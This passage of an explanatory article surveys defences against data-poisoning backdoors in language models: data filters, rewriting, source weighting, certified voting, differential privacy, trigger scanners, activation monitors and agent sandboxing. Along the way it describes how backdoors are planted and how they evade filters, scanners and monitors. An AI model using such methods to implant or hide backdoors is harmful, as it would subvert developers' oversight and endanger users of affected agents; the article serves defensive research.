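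The public pipelines that Zhang and colleagues reproduced don't use a perplexity filter. They also tested data from three published poisoning attacks, one of which used a rare word as a trigger in film reviews. Relative to clean versions of the same reviews, a perplexity filter lowered the poisoned reviews' survival rate by 3.4 percentage points, and the three text pipelines made no difference.

Quality classifiers, which are small models trained to recognize good text, are no better at spotting errors. One that scores educational value rated Poison Fountain text slightly higher than FineWeb (1.21 versus 1.14). When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's classifier directly, it passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Most of this poison imitates technical documentation, and such classifiers give high scores to a confident explanatory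 style.

Asking a larger language model to check the facts would be more direct, but it isn't reliable yet. Six models given the same instructions as the human checkers agreed with them only weakly to moderately on which documents were defective, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

#### Rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. This was the most effective step that Graf and colleagues tested against rare triggers. After rewriting, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of documents. For an attack that makes a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answer survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%.

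If these rates held more generally, rewriting would reduce 10,000 gibberish documents to about 120. Rewriting therefore helps most against rare triggers, which clean data barely dilutes, and much less against false claims. It works only if the developer leaves out the originals.

The poison that Hu and colleagues wrote might be harder to remove by rewriting the documents. Their more effective design states the link between trigger and action in prose, as a manual would, and their file-path trigger looks like ordinary text. A careful rewrite could well preserve both, but nobody has tested this.

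#### Subsampling and source weighting

The simplest step is to train on a random part of the collected data. If a developer keeps 5% of a corpus that contains 1,000 poisoned documents, about 50 remain. The poisoning rate stays the same, so subsampling helps only if the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. In that case, it works as well as a filter that removes 95% of them, and the attacker can't evade it by writing more convincing documents.

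Subsampling also discards 95% of the clean data, and developers of the largest models need most of the good text they can find. An attacker can compensate by planting 20 times as many documents. Subsampling makes more sense for sources with far more text than the developer needs.

Weighting applies the same idea source by source. If a model sees documents from source $s$ on average $w_s$ times, and $N_s$ poisoned documents from that source remain after filtering, the total number of exposures to poison is

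$$N_{\text{seen}}=\sum_s w_s N_s.$$

Giving anonymous web pages a weight of 0.5 halves their contribution. Repeating a trusted source three times triples the contribution of any poison in it, so a developer who favours Wikipedia also makes a successful timed edit more useful to an attacker. Repeating one document may help an attacker less than including the same number of different documents, and these studies didn't measure how weighting affects a backdoor.

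### Poison that never shows the behaviour

A developer who searches the corpus for a particular behaviour may not find it, even if the data teaches it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to connect a secret prompt with a secret response, although that sequence appeared nowhere in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, but they acknowledge that the same method could implant something harmful.

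Training on any text pushes a model's weights in some direction. The researchers searched for texts that push in nearly the same direction as the secret would. For a secret prompt $x$ with response $y$, they looked for a text $z$ that gives a high value of

$$\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\bigr),$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

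Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In one experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens. They trained models of that size on 5 billion tokens, so the poison came to 150,000 tokens, or about 290 sequences of 512 tokens. That is roughly as many pieces of poisoned text as in the 250-document experiments, but there was much less clean data, and they didn't vary the amount of clean data independently of the poison.

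In the strongest case, the odds that an untouched model would have passed the test were less than one in $10^{55}$. But this figure measures only how confidently an owner can detect the training. A model can pass without ever giving the secret answer, because the test checks only whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely choices. A random token is among them about 0.04% of the time, so even a modest shift in the model is detectable. An attacker who wants a model to act on a trigger needs a much stronger effect.

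The poison was easy to spot by other means. It consisted of jumbled words, and a standard quality classifier rated every piece as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues report an average perplexity of 8.6 and describe this as easy to filter. That value would be normal for readable text, so it is probably the logarithm of the perplexity, which would be around 5,400. Deduplication would also have weakened the attack, because the researchers inserted the same texts repeatedly.

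These results show a limit of one kind of filtering, the search for known bad content. They would matter much more if someone produced the same effect with fluent text. The method currently requires a trained model similar to the target, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knows how the target splits text into tokens.

### Records of where text came from

Poisoned documents are hard to recognize by their content, so several researchers recommend paying more attention to where data comes from. Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, argue that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. They suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. But they think developers can't guarantee clean data, so they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

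Graf and colleagues propose more specific measures. Developers could separate comments from a page's main text and either delete them or filter them more strictly. They could treat pages as riskier if anyone can post there without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag newly added comments. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people can post.

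Such measures depend on the records developers keep with each document, such as its address and collection time. The Nepenthes trap generates text automatically, but researchers who searched FineWeb for its pages could match the one they found to a particular Common Crawl capture because the two timestamps agreed to the second. A developer who discovered one poisoned page could use the same records to remove everything else from that website. Zhang and colleagues add that public posts can identify sources to exclude, since all three sites whose output they traced into the archive had been mentioned on Reddit.

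A document's origin is an imperfect guide to whether it is safe. An expired domain keeps its old reputation after an attacker buys it, and a Wikipedia article comes from a trusted source even if somebody changed it an hour earlier. Poisoned comments are even harder to filter by origin, because each one can appear on a different legitimate website. Checking records of ownership changes and earlier versions would catch some of these cases, which a list of approved domains would miss.

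Official bodies use different measures for the threat that such records are meant to address. Vassilev's NIST presentation uses a share of the data, while the UK AI Security Institute uses a number of documents. The proposals by Hu, Graf, Zhang and their colleagues set no numerical limit of either kind. Hu and colleagues come closest, writing that filters need "near-perfect recall", meaning they must catch almost every poisoned document.

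Developers could cap the number of documents they accept from any one source. With a cap of ten per domain, an attacker would need at least 25 domains to place 250 poisoned documents, and with a cap of one, 250 domains. At the prices Carlini and colleagues found, buying that many domains might not deter a determined attacker, but it would create more purchases that someone could notice. The cap would have to be much higher for large websites that host many people's writing, where a limit per account would make more sense. A cap per domain also wouldn't stop an attacker from posting one poisoned comment on each of 250 websites.

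## Guarantees stated in counts, and finding backdoors after training

No filter catches every planted document, so developers also need defenses that work when some poison gets into training. Two training methods mathematically guarantee a limit on the poison's effect, up to a certain number of poisoned examples. We can therefore work out what protection against 250 documents would require. Developers can also search a finished model for backdoors or restrict what it can do.

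### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any others. It therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

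Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. The most damage one poisoned example can do is to move a vote from the first to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After $N$ poisoned examples, the gap is at least $n_1-n_2-2N$, so the answer can't change as long as

$$N \le \left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The $-1$ allows for ties. To tolerate 250 inserted examples, the gap must be at least 501 votes. This requires at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, they must all agree. With 1,000 models, the winner would need 751 votes if all the others went to one rival.

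The guarantee applies to each input separately and covers every kind of poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this includes backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't also fool clean models. A prompt that contains the trigger gets its own vote, with its own gap, and the models trained without poison still vote for the normal answer.

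The method loses accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. The table gives results for two image datasets. Its last column shows the number of inserted or removed training images that the method provably tolerates for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
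| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the method tolerates more than 250 changes. On photographs, adding models weakened the guarantee. With 1,000 models, each was trained on about 50 images and was right only 23% of the time, so their votes were spread across different labels.

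A larger dataset helps against poisoning here, unlike in ordinary training. If a model needs $m$ examples to be reasonably accurate, a dataset of $D$ examples is enough to train $D/m$ models and can tolerate up to about $D/2m$ poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can beat this method by more than a constant factor, if its conjecture is right and the method uses the most data-efficient models.

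Protecting a language model's pretraining this way would require pretraining at least 501 separate models. Splitting a corpus of 15 trillion tokens among them would give each about 30 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every answer would require running all of the models, which have about 750 billion parameters in total. A vote can be more accurate than the individual models (the 3,000 digit models were each right only half the time), but it can't supply an ability that none of them has.

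Fewer models might be enough in practice. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can take complete control of a model, whereas 100 documents failed to implant even the gibberish backdoor in every pretraining run. If a developer split a corpus among 20 models, 250 poisoned documents would put only about 12 or 13 in each part. An attacker would need more than 2,000 documents to exceed 100 per part. This is an estimate, not a guarantee, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the hash function, since someone who did could write documents that are all assigned to a few chosen parts.

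### Voting on generated text

Guarantees are harder to give for language models because each token depends on the ones before it and there are many acceptable ways to word an answer. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore separate stability, which means that the poison can't change the output, from validity, which means that it can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often what a developer cares about.

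Suppose 100 models vote on the next word: 45 for one harmless word, 40 for another and 15 for a harmful one. Three poisoned examples could put the second harmless word ahead of the first. Making the harmful word win would take at least 19, with 12 taking votes from the first word and 7 from the second, which leaves 33, 33 and 34 votes. The algorithm calculates this minimum for any target.

Ghitu and Wicker tested it on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. That is nearly the maximum possible with 500 models.

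The models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this fine-tuning. The guarantee concerns only whether poison could have changed the choice, so it doesn't help with the third of cases where the choice was wrong.

Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU because each was a LoRA fine-tune on 100 examples. The main drawback was the time needed to run them. An answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3, although enough GPUs working in parallel could bring the time back down. Another version trained only the last three layers, so the models could share most of the computation. It was about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

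The tool-calling guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote.

The guarantees are also much weaker for open-ended conversation, where even unpoisoned models soon choose different words. With 20 models trained on parts of a preference dataset, the first token was provably safe from one changed example on 86% to 95% of prompts, but from nine changed examples on only 10% to 46%. Against one change, the guaranteed part of the answer averaged about six tokens. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the nine-change figures to between 42% and 62% without further training. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes another variant, which gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. The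 models can also save time by generating whole phrases separately and voting on those, but their votes are split among more options as the phrases get longer.

Voting reduced the success rate of a real attack by more than was guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data using the method from *PoisonBench*. In the worst case, which promoted Tesla, the attack's success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the vote of 20. Each model's part of the data should still have been about 10% poison, so a lower poisoning rate can't explain the drop, but having a twentieth as many poisoned examples might. However, voting on every token also suppresses any behaviour that most of the models don't show at that token, so this is only weak evidence that the count matters.

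### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing individual training examples. It limits how much any one example can affect the result of training, so it also limits the effect of poisoned examples. The usual method for neural networks caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) worked out how much protection differential privacy gives against poisoning.

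Let $M(D)$ be the model that results from training on dataset $D$. Because of the noise, it is random. Training is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P\bigl(M(D')\in S\bigr)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\bigl(M(D)\in S\bigr).$$

If $S$ is the set of all models with a certain backdoor, one poisoned example can multiply the chance of getting such a model by at most $e^\epsilon$. Each additional example can multiply it by up to $e^\epsilon$ again, so the limit for $k$ examples is $e^{k\epsilon}$.

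With 250 poisoned examples and $\epsilon=1$, the limit is $e^{250}$, or about $10^{108}$, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. With $\epsilon=0.01$ it is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, so a chance of one in a million could rise to at most 12 in a million. The same limit means the attacker needs at least $(\ln\tau)/\epsilon$ poisoned examples to multiply the chance by $\tau$. Going from one in a million to 50% would take at least about 1,300 examples at $\epsilon=0.01$, but could take as few as seven at $\epsilon=2$.

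Language-model training has reached $\epsilon=2$, but at a considerable cost. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter Google model, described at its release as the largest open-weight language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee has a second number, $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$, which allows a small probability on top of the $e^\epsilon$ limit. For $k$ examples the full limit is

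$$P\bigl(M(D')\in S\bigr)\le e^{k\epsilon}P\bigl(M(D)\in S\bigr)+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}.$$

At VaultGemma's settings, the last term alone exceeds 1 at $k=13$. The guarantee then puts no limit on the probability of a backdoor, even one that clean training could never have produced.

An "example" in VaultGemma's guarantee is also shorter than a document: it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The text of the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues would fill more than 400 such sequences. Repeats count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

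VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%. VaultGemma's developers say it is roughly as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it also stated a higher share of false facts than any of the non-private Gemma models tested. On science topics from Wikipedia articles created after 2020, it gave no more correct information than GPT-2 XL, which was trained before those articles existed.

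Some loss of this kind seems hard to avoid. A training method that prevents a model from learning a backdoor from a few hundred documents would also make it harder for the model to learn an obscure fact from that many.

The actual protection may be stronger than the guarantee. In experiments on simpler models, Ma and colleagues found that attacks with enough poison succeeded but were less effective than the theory allowed. VaultGemma's developers also detected no memorized text when they tested about a million training samples, although every earlier non-private Gemma model had memorized some. Training a model with VaultGemma's settings on data that includes 250 poisoned documents would test this directly.

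### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Ordinary capability tests didn't reveal the backdoor in the agents trained by Hu and colleagues, because the tests didn't include the trigger. Guessing the trigger doesn't help either, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{25}$ possible five-token triggers.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Its method relies on backdoored models often memorizing the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tries each one in front of ordinary questions.

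A real trigger tends to leave three signs. First, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones) is mostly among the trigger's tokens, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. Second, the output becomes more predictable. Third, it differs sharply from the model's normal answer. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and tests the top ten, without needing to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

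Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

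They also ran two earlier scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan works only if the hidden behaviour is known in advance.

| Backdoored model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
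| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These are a competitor's measurements, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not be exact.

The more important limitation is that all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the researchers trained their own models until the models had learned the poisoned data thoroughly. A model that saw 250 poisoned web pages once each during pretraining may not have memorized any of them well enough to repeat. Those pages also wouldn't appear after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. The detection rates therefore may not apply to the pretraining attacks that the count results make most worrying.

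Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through a paid service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

#### Triggers that are easier or harder to find

A scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But the Llama refusal backdoor made by Souly and colleagues rarely responded to a similar phrase, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions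 of the trigger.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find, because there may be no fixed string to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the investigator already knew the hidden behaviour and was looking for its trigger. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

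Comparing a suspect model with another model can suggest where to look for a backdoor's trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the comparison suggested prompts about playing an archaic character. Another model's trigger was a deployment tag, and the comparison ranked strings about deployment first. None of the suggested prompts set off either backdoor, so an investigator would have had a lead but no proof that a backdoor existed.

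#### Watching activations while the model runs

A developer can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier work in which simple linear classifiers were applied to the activations of models with deliberately implanted backdoors. The classifiers ranked a randomly chosen case of imminent bad behaviour above a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build them had nothing to do with the trigger.

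That score isn't an error rate. As with document filters, false alarms would far outnumber real cases when triggers are rare, even if the false-alarm rate were low. Such a monitor may be good enough to pause an agent before a dangerous action, but not to establish that a model has a backdoor.

Pretraining backdoors may also be harder to isolate inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase. About ten attention heads (small components that carry information between tokens) together recognized the phrase, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found, in related models with up to 24 billion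 parameters, that many of the heads involved also handle the output language in normal use. A search for a separate backdoor component could therefore find nothing, and disabling the shared heads might damage the model's French.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer who can't show that either the data or the model is clean can still restrict what an agent does. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment), giving them only the permissions they need, allowing only approved commands, and requiring a person to confirm risky ones. A separate classifier can also check each command before it runs.

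These limits work regardless of the trigger or the number of poisoned documents, because the agent in the experiment does no harm until it runs the attacker's command. A sandbox without internet access would stop that command from downloading anything. This is especially helpful against triggers such as ordinary file paths, which a developer can't remove from the input without making the agent less useful. A blocked command is also a warning, and the input that preceded it may contain the trigger.

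Checking the downloaded script once is not enough, because the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the model. If a classifier misses 1% of malicious commands, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, unless someone acts on the earlier alarms. Human confirmation can also fail, because a person who approves dozens of routine commands a day may approve a bad one without reading it.

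The limits also offer little protection when the harmful behaviour resembles the agent's normal work. A coding agent must be allowed to write code, and Hu and colleagues describe subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each project as particularly concerning. They did not test whether poisoning pretraining data can durably implant this behaviour. If it can, a sandbox would contain the agent while it worked, but the flawed code would still leave the sandbox as the finished product. Code review and security testing would have to catch the flaws, as they would a human programmer's mistakes.
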